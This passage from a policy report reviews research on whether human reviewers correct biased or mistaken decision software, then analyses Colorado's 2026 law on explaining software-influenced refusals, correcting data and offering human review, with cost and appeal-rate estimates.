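But this distrust did not protect applicants from the generic models. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans, but with a generic model they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair models removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias, because participants tended to prefer applicants from their own country. Even a small influence from the AI changed who benefited, and participants' own preferences affected their choices with or without AI.

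The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer and were reluctant to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Lenders and employers have much the same difficulty getting feedback because of selective labels, meaning that they see outcomes only for the people they accept.

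### Teachers, social workers and judges

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece that tested whether people correct a machine less readily than a colleague. The teachers reviewed a student's work alongside a deliberately wrong suggested score of 5 out of 10. According to PsyPost, the work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers told each teacher, at random, either that the score came from an AI system or that it came from a person, and measured how far the teacher's final mark was from the correct one.

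When the suggested score was too harsh, the error left after teachers' corrections was 22% larger if they thought the score came from AI rather than a colleague. When the score was too generous, the label made no significant difference. A harsh mark resembles a wrongful refusal, so this pattern is worse for applicants than for the organisation. However, marking with a checklist is easier than judging whether a visitor will go home, and the teachers had a correct answer to find.

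Social workers did better in a field experiment on child protection, *Better Together?* (2025). They decided which reports of possible harm to investigate, and some could see a risk score. Among children with a score of 20 whom workers chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when workers could not see the score, and only 0.1 above when they could. Workers who saw the score were therefore better at recognising the exceptions to it, and the paper finds no significant benefit from making them follow it more closely.

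Two studies of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, suggest that staff can correct an algorithm. In one, the gap between the rates at which staff opened cases on Black and white children was 9%, compared with 20% if they had followed the algorithm alone. In the other, staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when it displayed a wrong score, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

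In Kentucky, a reform set a recommended bail condition for each level of risk, and judges overrode it in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, reports that several recent field studies found frequent overrides, whereas participants in one laboratory study changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. A high override rate doesn't show that officials use their discretion well. The review cites one study in which a subset of judges did better than the algorithm, and another in which defendants' race predicted when judges would depart from the algorithm's advice.

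Even after reviewers justify overriding a score, others may still use it. Prison staff in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites several cases in which staff lowered a high score and explained why, but prosecutors quoted the original score when they opposed release.

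### A field experiment on real applicants

The test closest to the situation of a job or visa applicant took place at a selective US university. For *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues built two models that predicted a student's chance of admission. The models were about equally accurate, but one was trained on a single year of decisions and the other on two. They gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants. Admissions officers saw only one randomly chosen model's score for each person, so the researchers could measure the effect of receiving the higher score without knowingly giving anyone a worse model.

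Applicants whose officers saw the higher of the two scores were 0.42 percentage points more likely to get in, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The effect did not grow steadily as the gap between the two scores widened. Lee and colleagues conclude that officers treated the score as one piece of evidence among many.

The result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. The standard error was 0.33 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of about 1.1. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so a gain of 1.1 points would raise their chances by more than a quarter.

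The university's process also encouraged independent judgement. Officers read essays and recommendation letters, and the models had no access to the letters. No score led to automatic rejection. An employer whose recruiters stop reading after the top 50 CVs could not expect the same result.

Recruitment has little comparable evidence. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that few studies have measured whether recruiters, AI systems or the two together make the fairest choices.

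### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed an official's discretion and seven asked for "meaningful" human input. None defined "meaningful" precisely. (Statutory definitions have appeared since, as in Colorado's 2026 law.)

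Green cites evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept bad advice and reject good advice. If so, he argues, requiring human oversight does little to protect anyone but makes a flawed tool look safe enough to adopt. An agency can then praise the software as more accurate than its staff and, when critics object, call it only a second opinion. Green finds both claims in the Austrian employment service's defence of an algorithm that helped decide what support job seekers received.

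The other step concerns who gets blamed. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief had himself said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the leaders who chose such a tool were more responsible than the staff who used it. The Canadian immigration department said that a human officer had made the decision to refuse Kémy Adé, which likewise drew attention away from the software that had invented her duties.

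If a tool needs frequent correction, Green would have the agency improve it or stop using it, rather than let it decide without people. Before adopting any tool, an agency would have to show evidence that its staff can oversee it, and the public would review that evidence. Amsterdam came close to this when it tested its fraud model on real applications and then dropped it.

### What helps reviewers

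The newer evidence weakens Green's first step. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people caught about 80% of a face recognition system's false matches at its strictest setting. These reviewers had evidence of their own because they could compare two photographs. Someone checking a prediction that a tenant will miss rent has nothing similar to look at. The study also supports one of Green's concerns, because stricter settings produced fewer false matches but the remaining ones were harder to spot.

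Independent information seems to matter most. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which extra contextual information improved professional radiologists' diagnoses on average, while AI predictions did not. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending, concludes that human judgement is most needed in ambiguous cases.

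Giving reviewers more time should also help. Research cited in *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) found that people rely more on algorithms when they have to decide quickly, which is a reason to worry about visa officers who may spend two minutes on a file.

An organisation can also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the score. Green accepts that this can improve decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it, along with written reasons for both agreeing and disagreeing with the software. If officials have to justify only their overrides, busy ones have a reason to agree.

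The evidence on training is mixed. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who had been warned later said they had noticed mistakes, compared with 81.6% of the others, and the warning also made them absorb less of the AI's bias. Green cites earlier research in which training reduced automation bias but could not eliminate it. He is also sceptical of explanations, which made people trust wrong advice more in several studies. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, reports that explanations specifically about fairness helped.

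Some defenders of oversight think this debate is too narrow. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, argues that human oversight also serves accountability and empathy. A refused applicant may want somebody to listen and answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to involve a person, but it does not justify using a tool that makes many mistakes.

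### Three jobs called human review

Laws and companies use "human review" for three different jobs, and the experiments do not cover them equally.

| Job | What the reviewer has | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every decision | The file and the software's recommendation | Most of the experiments above, with mixed results |
| Checking a sample | Many finished cases, which can reveal a pattern | Little direct evidence |
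| Reconsidering a case when the applicant objects | The file and usually something new from the applicant | Indirect evidence that new information improves decisions |

Wilson and colleagues and Gaudeul and colleagues studied people who approve every decision, so their experiments don't show that a person who reads an applicant's objection will be equally passive. Lee and colleagues also studied officers who decided every case, but those officers had information the models lacked.

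Reviewers who check a sample of decisions can notice a bias that is invisible in a single file. They usually do this after the decisions are made, so they find the harm late. If they sample only approvals, as in Canada's visa checks, they miss wrongful refusals.

Reconsideration usually gives the reviewer a reason to change the result. Monica Douglas, one of the SafeRent plaintiffs, appealed, and her new landlord accepted her. But the applicant has to start the process. Green points out that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask, and that the review may come too late to prevent the harm.

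### How many wrongful refusals survive

In a 2026 experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that sometimes gave confident wrong answers. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, participants accepted those answers about 80% of the time. Suppose software recommends refusing 400 of 1,000 applicants, and 50 of those 400 should have been accepted. A reviewer who followed wrong recommendations at the same rate would still refuse about 40 of the 50. Professionals reviewing applications may do better or worse.

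The reviewer corrects 10 of the 50 wrongful refusals and leaves 40 in place. If the other 600 people all deserve to be accepted, a reviewer who turns down just 10 of them (1.7%) out of misplaced distrust adds as many wrongful refusals as the review removed.

Now suppose that 20 of the 40 were refused because a document was missing, such as a payslip from a second job, and that each of them can supply it. With the new evidence, the reviewer upholds the wrong refusal only 20% of the time. That figure is an assumption, since none of these experiments measured it.

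| Share of the 20 who object | Wrongful refusals left |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| One in ten | About 38 |
| Half | 32 |
| All | 24 |

A second review without new facts would achieve less. If the reviewer came to the 20 files fresh, they would rescue four people at the same 80% rate. A reviewer who has already agreed with the software once will probably rescue fewer.

The result therefore depends heavily on whether the refusal notice tells people which fact counted against them. Raising the share who object from one in ten to a half saves about six people. To save as many by improving the first review, the organisation would have to cut the share of wrong recommendations its reviewers follow to two-thirds.

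The other 20 people have no missing fact to supply. The software may have given too much weight to an old debt, as Mary Louis said SafeRent's score did. Checking a sample of refusals could help them. The first review leaves 390 refusals, 40 of them wrongful, so a random 50 would include about five wrongful ones. A checker who judged those files without seeing the recommendation might find most of the five, but one who saw it and followed it 80% of the time would find only one. The organisation would then have to reopen the other refusals to help anyone outside the sample.

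## Colorado's 2026 law on notice, correction and human review

Reconsidering a refusal helps most when applicants know what counted against them and can add new information. From 1 January 2027, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* will require many decision-makers to explain refusals that software influenced, let applicants correct wrong data and, within limits, have a person reconsider the decision. The law covers jobs, housing, loans, education, insurance, health care, and essential public services and benefits. It replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect.

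### What lawmakers gave up

Colorado was the first US state to pass a comprehensive AI law, as Boudjalis notes in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*. The 2024 act would have required vendors and decision-makers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems. Decision-makers would also have had to run risk-management programmes and assess each system's impact. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but urged lawmakers to revise it before it took effect.

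Businesses objected that the duties were expensive and hard to define. Lawmakers postponed the act's start from February to June 2026 and spent two years and three legislative sessions trying to amend it, according to Mondaq (2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order singled out Colorado's act on the grounds that the act might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

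xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued the state. On 27 April 2026 a federal court blocked enforcement of the 2024 act while the case continued, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. The attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports. Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. It omits the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes, as Davis Polk (2026) explains.

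Supporters of the 2026 law can argue that the 2024 act required companies to prevent a harm that many of them could not measure. Most of New York's published audits were missing sex or race data for some applicants, and an employer that rejects 40 people a year can rarely tell bias from chance. Even an employer that cannot measure bias can send rejected applicants an explanation.

Lawmakers dropped the duties that did not depend on applicants taking action. Suppose an employer's software passes 40% of men and 20% of women. The 2024 act would have required the employer to look for such a gap. Under the new act, the employer can send every woman it rejects an accurate explanation without comparing the pass rates. Colorado's anti-discrimination law still applies, but someone has to discover the gap before suing over it.

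The new act may help people who do sue. It confirms that both vendors and decision-makers can be liable under state discrimination law, divides liability according to each one's share of the fault, and voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Workday and SafeRent both argued that their customers made the decisions. In Colorado, a vendor could still use that argument to reduce its share of the fault, and it would not be liable if a customer used the product in a way the vendor had not intended or marketed.

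### When software "materially influences" a decision

The act applies only if software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking the applicant.

Suppose an employer gives 40% of the weight to a recruiter's reading of the CV, 30% to a phone call and 30% to a score from a vendor's software, and interviews anyone with at least 70 points. An applicant gets 80 from the recruiter, 75 for the call and 40 from the software, for a total of 66.5. If the software had given 60, the total would have been 72.5, enough for an interview. New York's audit law would not cover this tool, because the recruiter's reading has more weight, but Colorado's act should, because the score changed the result.

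A decision can fall under the act even if a person signs off on it, because the act also covers output that only guides or assists a person. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the attorney general's rules presume that a score influenced the decision if the decision-maker looked at it before or while deciding.

An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. A decision that went against the software also counts as evidence. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees the software's scores. The presumption applies, but the employer can probably rebut it with records of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager simply hires the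 top name on a ranked list.

The US Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version, which presumed that the output had influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker had seen it and the outcome matched it. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. Agreement in a single decision doesn't prove influence, but only the employer has the records that show how its reviewers work, so an applicant who had to prove influence would almost always fail.

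The presumption also lets employers avoid the act in a way that may benefit applicants. The act does not cover an employer that can prove a careful, independent review of every file. That employer's applicants get a proper review before a refusal, but no right to an explanation or a second review afterwards.

The act excludes some software, including fraud-prevention technology and tools used only to summarise, organise or route information. The error in Canada's refusal of Kémy Adé came from a summary that described work she had never done. An employer that used a similar summary to reject a job applicant might not have to disclose it. A model like Amsterdam's, which picked out welfare applications for investigation, might fall under the fraud exclusion.

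### California's different test

California's privacy rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's act. They apply only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A human counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

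| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Software that the rules cover | Replaces human decision-making | Materially influences the decision |
| Effect of a qualified human reviewer | The rules no longer apply | The decision-maker may be able to rebut the presumption of influence |
| Organisations | Businesses with about $28 million in revenue or large-scale data use | Any size, including nonprofits |
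| Before use | Detailed notice, including any right to opt out | Brief notice, which can be a public posting |
| After a refusal | Information about the output, on request | Explanation within 30 days, without a request |
| Human review | A business must offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, with exceptions | On request, if commercially reasonable |

California's opt-out is stronger than anything in Colorado's act because it lets people avoid the software before it judges them. But a business does not have to offer job applicants an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the software solely to assess how well they would do the job, and the software works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

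California's test resembles the European ban on solely automated decisions. A business can avoid the rules by having a qualified person review each decision, though the experiments on reviewers suggest that this person may still follow the software. If a company operates in both states, the same recruiter's review could therefore exempt its software from California's rules but not Colorado's.

### Following one refused applicant

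Suppose a landlord in Denver refuses a woman's application for a flat on 1 March 2027 because of a vendor's risk score. The table shows what the landlord owes her, using the deadlines Staney gives for the attorney general's rules, and where she could drop out.

| Step | What the landlord owes her | How she could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A clear notice before it uses the software | She does not see the posting, or the landlord thinks its software is outside the act |
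| Explanation | A disclosure within 30 days of the decision | The message goes to an old address, or she does not read it |
| More information | An answer within 15 days of her request | She does not ask, or the vendor keeps part of it secret |
| Correction | Instructions for seeing her data and correcting errors | The data are accurate but the score gives them too much weight |
| Human review | Confirmation within 10 days of her request and a result within 45 | The landlord says a review is not commercially reasonable, or has let the flat |

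The notice has limited value to her because the landlord can satisfy the act with a prominent link near the application form, and she has no right to refuse the scoring. The notice does tell her that software is involved, which Mary Louis learned only when a property manager rejected her.

The explanation matters most because the landlord must send it without being asked. It must describe the decision and the software's role in it, and tell the applicant how to get more information and use her rights. The statute does not expressly require the landlord to give reasons. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in draft in August, would require the specific principal reasons. A reference to internal standards would not be enough, but "credit score and length of employment" would. Like credit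 refusal notices in the rest of the United States, that explanation would not tell her how long she needed to have been employed.

The draft went further on scores. In one example, a landlord that charges a larger deposit must tell the tenant that they scored 82 out of 100 for likelihood of property damage, based on their rental history and credit score. The attorney general has since revised the rules. Crenshaw opposed a similar provision in the October version that would have let applicants see their score on request. Businesses worry that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model functions and cheat it. But without the score, applicants cannot tell how close they came to passing.

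If the Denver applicant finds someone else's eviction in her file, she can have it corrected. She cannot demand a correction to the score, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from the right to correction. A new score would not automatically get her the flat, so she should also ask for a review.

She may also have to write to several companies. The October draft would have given the landlord 15 days to list every third party that held the relevant data and explain how to contact each one. The Chamber called this impractical and wanted landlords to name only the company that had given them the data directly.

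Under the act, a human reviewer must have the training and authority to change the result, consider the primary evidence, understand the main factors behind the score, and not simply default to that score. The rules also forbid using AI to assist with the review, according to Staney.

The weak point is that the law requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which lets a decision-maker refuse because of the cost. The 2024 act required it if "technically feasible", a condition a company can almost always meet. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that the August draft regulations reversed the presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs, so a company would have to show why it could not offer a review. Being refused one flat when others are available might not qualify.

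Even a successful review may come too late. If a landlord refuses an applicant on 1 March and takes all the time the act allows, the explanation arrives on 31 March. The applicant asks for more information on 2 April and gets it on 17 April. She asks for a review on 20 April, and the landlord finishes it on 4 June, 95 days after the refusal. Few landlords would keep a flat empty that long, and nothing in the act requires them to. The review is more useful to someone seeking a continuing benefit, a loan or a flat from a landlord with many, because the applicant can still get one when the review ends.

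### The theory of contest

American lawyers usually trace such rights to due process, the constitutional guarantee that government will give people notice and a hearing before taking certain things from them. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off someone's welfare payments. The Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection, and the guarantee does not bind private landlords, employers or lenders.

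Law professor Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) examines how automation affects these protections, with Colorado as one of its main examples. Between 2004 and 2007, programmers built more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's public benefits system, which led to many wrong decisions. Neither the caseworkers who followed the system nor the people who lost benefits could see that the programmers had misread the law.

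Citron recommended that agencies keep audit trails showing which rules the software had applied. She also recommended that hearing officers learn about automation bias and explain in detail why they relied on a computer's decision. Colorado's act applies some of these ideas to private companies by requiring decision-makers to keep records for three years and train their reviewers, but it does not require reviewers to explain their reliance on the software.

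Individual review can also miss the wider effects of a coding error. If one applicant proves that a vendor's software confuses people with similar names, the same error has probably harmed others. But the act does not require the landlord to reopen their cases or the vendor to warn other landlords about that particular mistake.

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, also law professors, argued for a general right to contest in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They classify contest procedures by whether they use fixed rules, such as deadlines, or flexible standards, such as "reasonable". They also distinguish procedures that only provide a process from those that also give people substantive rights, which determine who should win.

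Colorado combines the attorney general's fixed deadlines with a flexible standard for whether a review happens at all. The reviewer must look at the evidence, but the law sets no test for the result, so a rental applicant who shows that a score exaggerated an old debt still has no right to the flat. US credit card law protects customers more. It lists the billing errors they can dispute and lets them withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. Similar protection is harder to arrange for applicants, because they have no account and so no payment to withhold.

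Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, raised a related problem in a comment to the attorney general. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, Thornhill argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough unless people can identify the grounds for a decision, investigate what may be wrong and present a relevant objection. Thornhill also wants decision-makers to record what their reviewers considered. Without that record, neither the applicant nor the attorney general can tell whether a reviewer reconsidered the decision or simply approved it again.

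### How many people ask, and how often they win

Colorado's act has not taken effect, so it has produced no figures yet. The best large-scale evidence on appeals comes from US health insurance, where people have had a right to appeal for years. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that customers of plans on the federal insurance marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023. Insurers reversed their decision in 44% of those appeals.

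The share was higher in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans. KFF reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refused requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the refusals they reconsidered. In the Federal Trade Commission's study of credit reports, about four in five people who disputed an error got some change to their file.

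These success rates suggest that many people who never appealed would have won. They do not mean that most refusals are wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because a doctor sends a missing document.

Applicants will probably ask less often than patients do. A patient has a policy, an insurer to call and perhaps a doctor who will handle the appeal, while a rejected job seeker can spend the time applying elsewhere. New York City received two complaints about hiring tools in two years, although its complaint system often failed to pass such complaints on.

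The rate of review requests can be low partly because many people never read that they have the right to ask. Suppose an employer rejects 9,800 people. Half open the message, a quarter of those read as far as the paragraph about their rights, and 40% of those readers ask for a review, which comes to 490 people, or 5%. If the employer put the right to review in the first sentence and half of the people who opened the message read it, 980 would ask, even if nobody felt more strongly about being rejected.

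### What review costs and who pays

At 15 minutes each, the 490 reviews would take about 123 hours. The total depends mostly on how many people ask.

| Share of the 9,800 who ask | Requests | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1%, as on the insurance marketplace | Under 98 | Under 25 |
| 5% | 490 | 123 |
| 11.7%, as in Medicare Advantage | 1,147 | 287 |
| Everyone | 9,800 | 2,450 |

If a reviewer costs the employer $40 an hour, the 5% row comes to $4,900, or 50 cents per rejected applicant. If the employer received 10,000 applications and hired 200 people, that would add $24.50 to the cost of each hire. An employer would find it hard to call that cost commercially unreasonable. If one review in ten changed the result, each corrected refusal would cost $100.

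Fifteen minutes may be enough to read a CV again, but not to check a tenant's bank statements or court records. At an hour each, the 490 reviews would cost $19,600. The employer would also need someone to sort requests, confirm identities and meet the deadlines. For a small business that receives only two or three requests a year, that work could cost more than the reviews.

Decision-makers spend less on reviews when few people request them, so they have little reason to make the right easy to use. Requests could become more common if applicants start using AI assistants to send one after every rejection. The employer in the example would then need more than one full-time reviewer, and it could not automate the reviews because the rules do not let AI assist with them. It might respond by claiming that reviews had become commercially unreasonable, or by having recruiters look more carefully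 before rejecting people.

The decision-maker pays for the reviewer, even if a vendor's score caused the problem. The act requires vendors to supply documentation, including instructions for human review, but not to do the reviews. A large employer could negotiate a lower price or make the vendor pay for reviews, because the act's limits on contracts cover only liability for discrimination. A landlord with 12 flats has less bargaining power. Applicants also have to spend time finding documents and writing the request.

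Crenshaw complains that the attorney general published no quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses. Such an analysis would also help applicants, because reviewers, courts and companies will otherwise have to decide what is commercially reasonable without agreed figures.

### Enforcement by one office

Applicants cannot sue over a missing notice or a refused review, because only the attorney general can enforce those duties. Violations count as deceptive trade practices under the state's consumer protection law. Before taking action, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. This requirement expires in 2030.

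A grace period works for a problem like a missing website link, which a company can add for future applicants, but it does less for people the company has already refused. For example, a landlord could start sending explanations in May, but an applicant it refused in March would already have lost the flat.

The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time post. That is about 830 hours, enough for roughly 100 complaints at eight hours each. The attorney general can use other staff, but the budget funds little time to look for companies that wrongly decide the act does not cover them. New York's experience suggests that complaints alone will not reveal such companies.

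Weiser's office filed its first draft of the rules on 11 August and held a public hearing on 26 October, following the timetable in the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. The Chamber asked for at least a year before companies had to comply. Weiser's office offered instead to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but his final term ends in January 2027 and his successor can set different priorities.

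The office adopted the rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December, according to Staney. The xAI lawsuit continues, and Staney reports that a court order has put enforcement on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. Companies may comply anyway, since they cannot know when the hold will end. But if it is still in place on 1 January, nobody will be able to force a company to send a refused applicant an explanation.

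From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year on how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to correct a violation. The act does not require anyone to count how many applicants asked for a human review or how many of them won.
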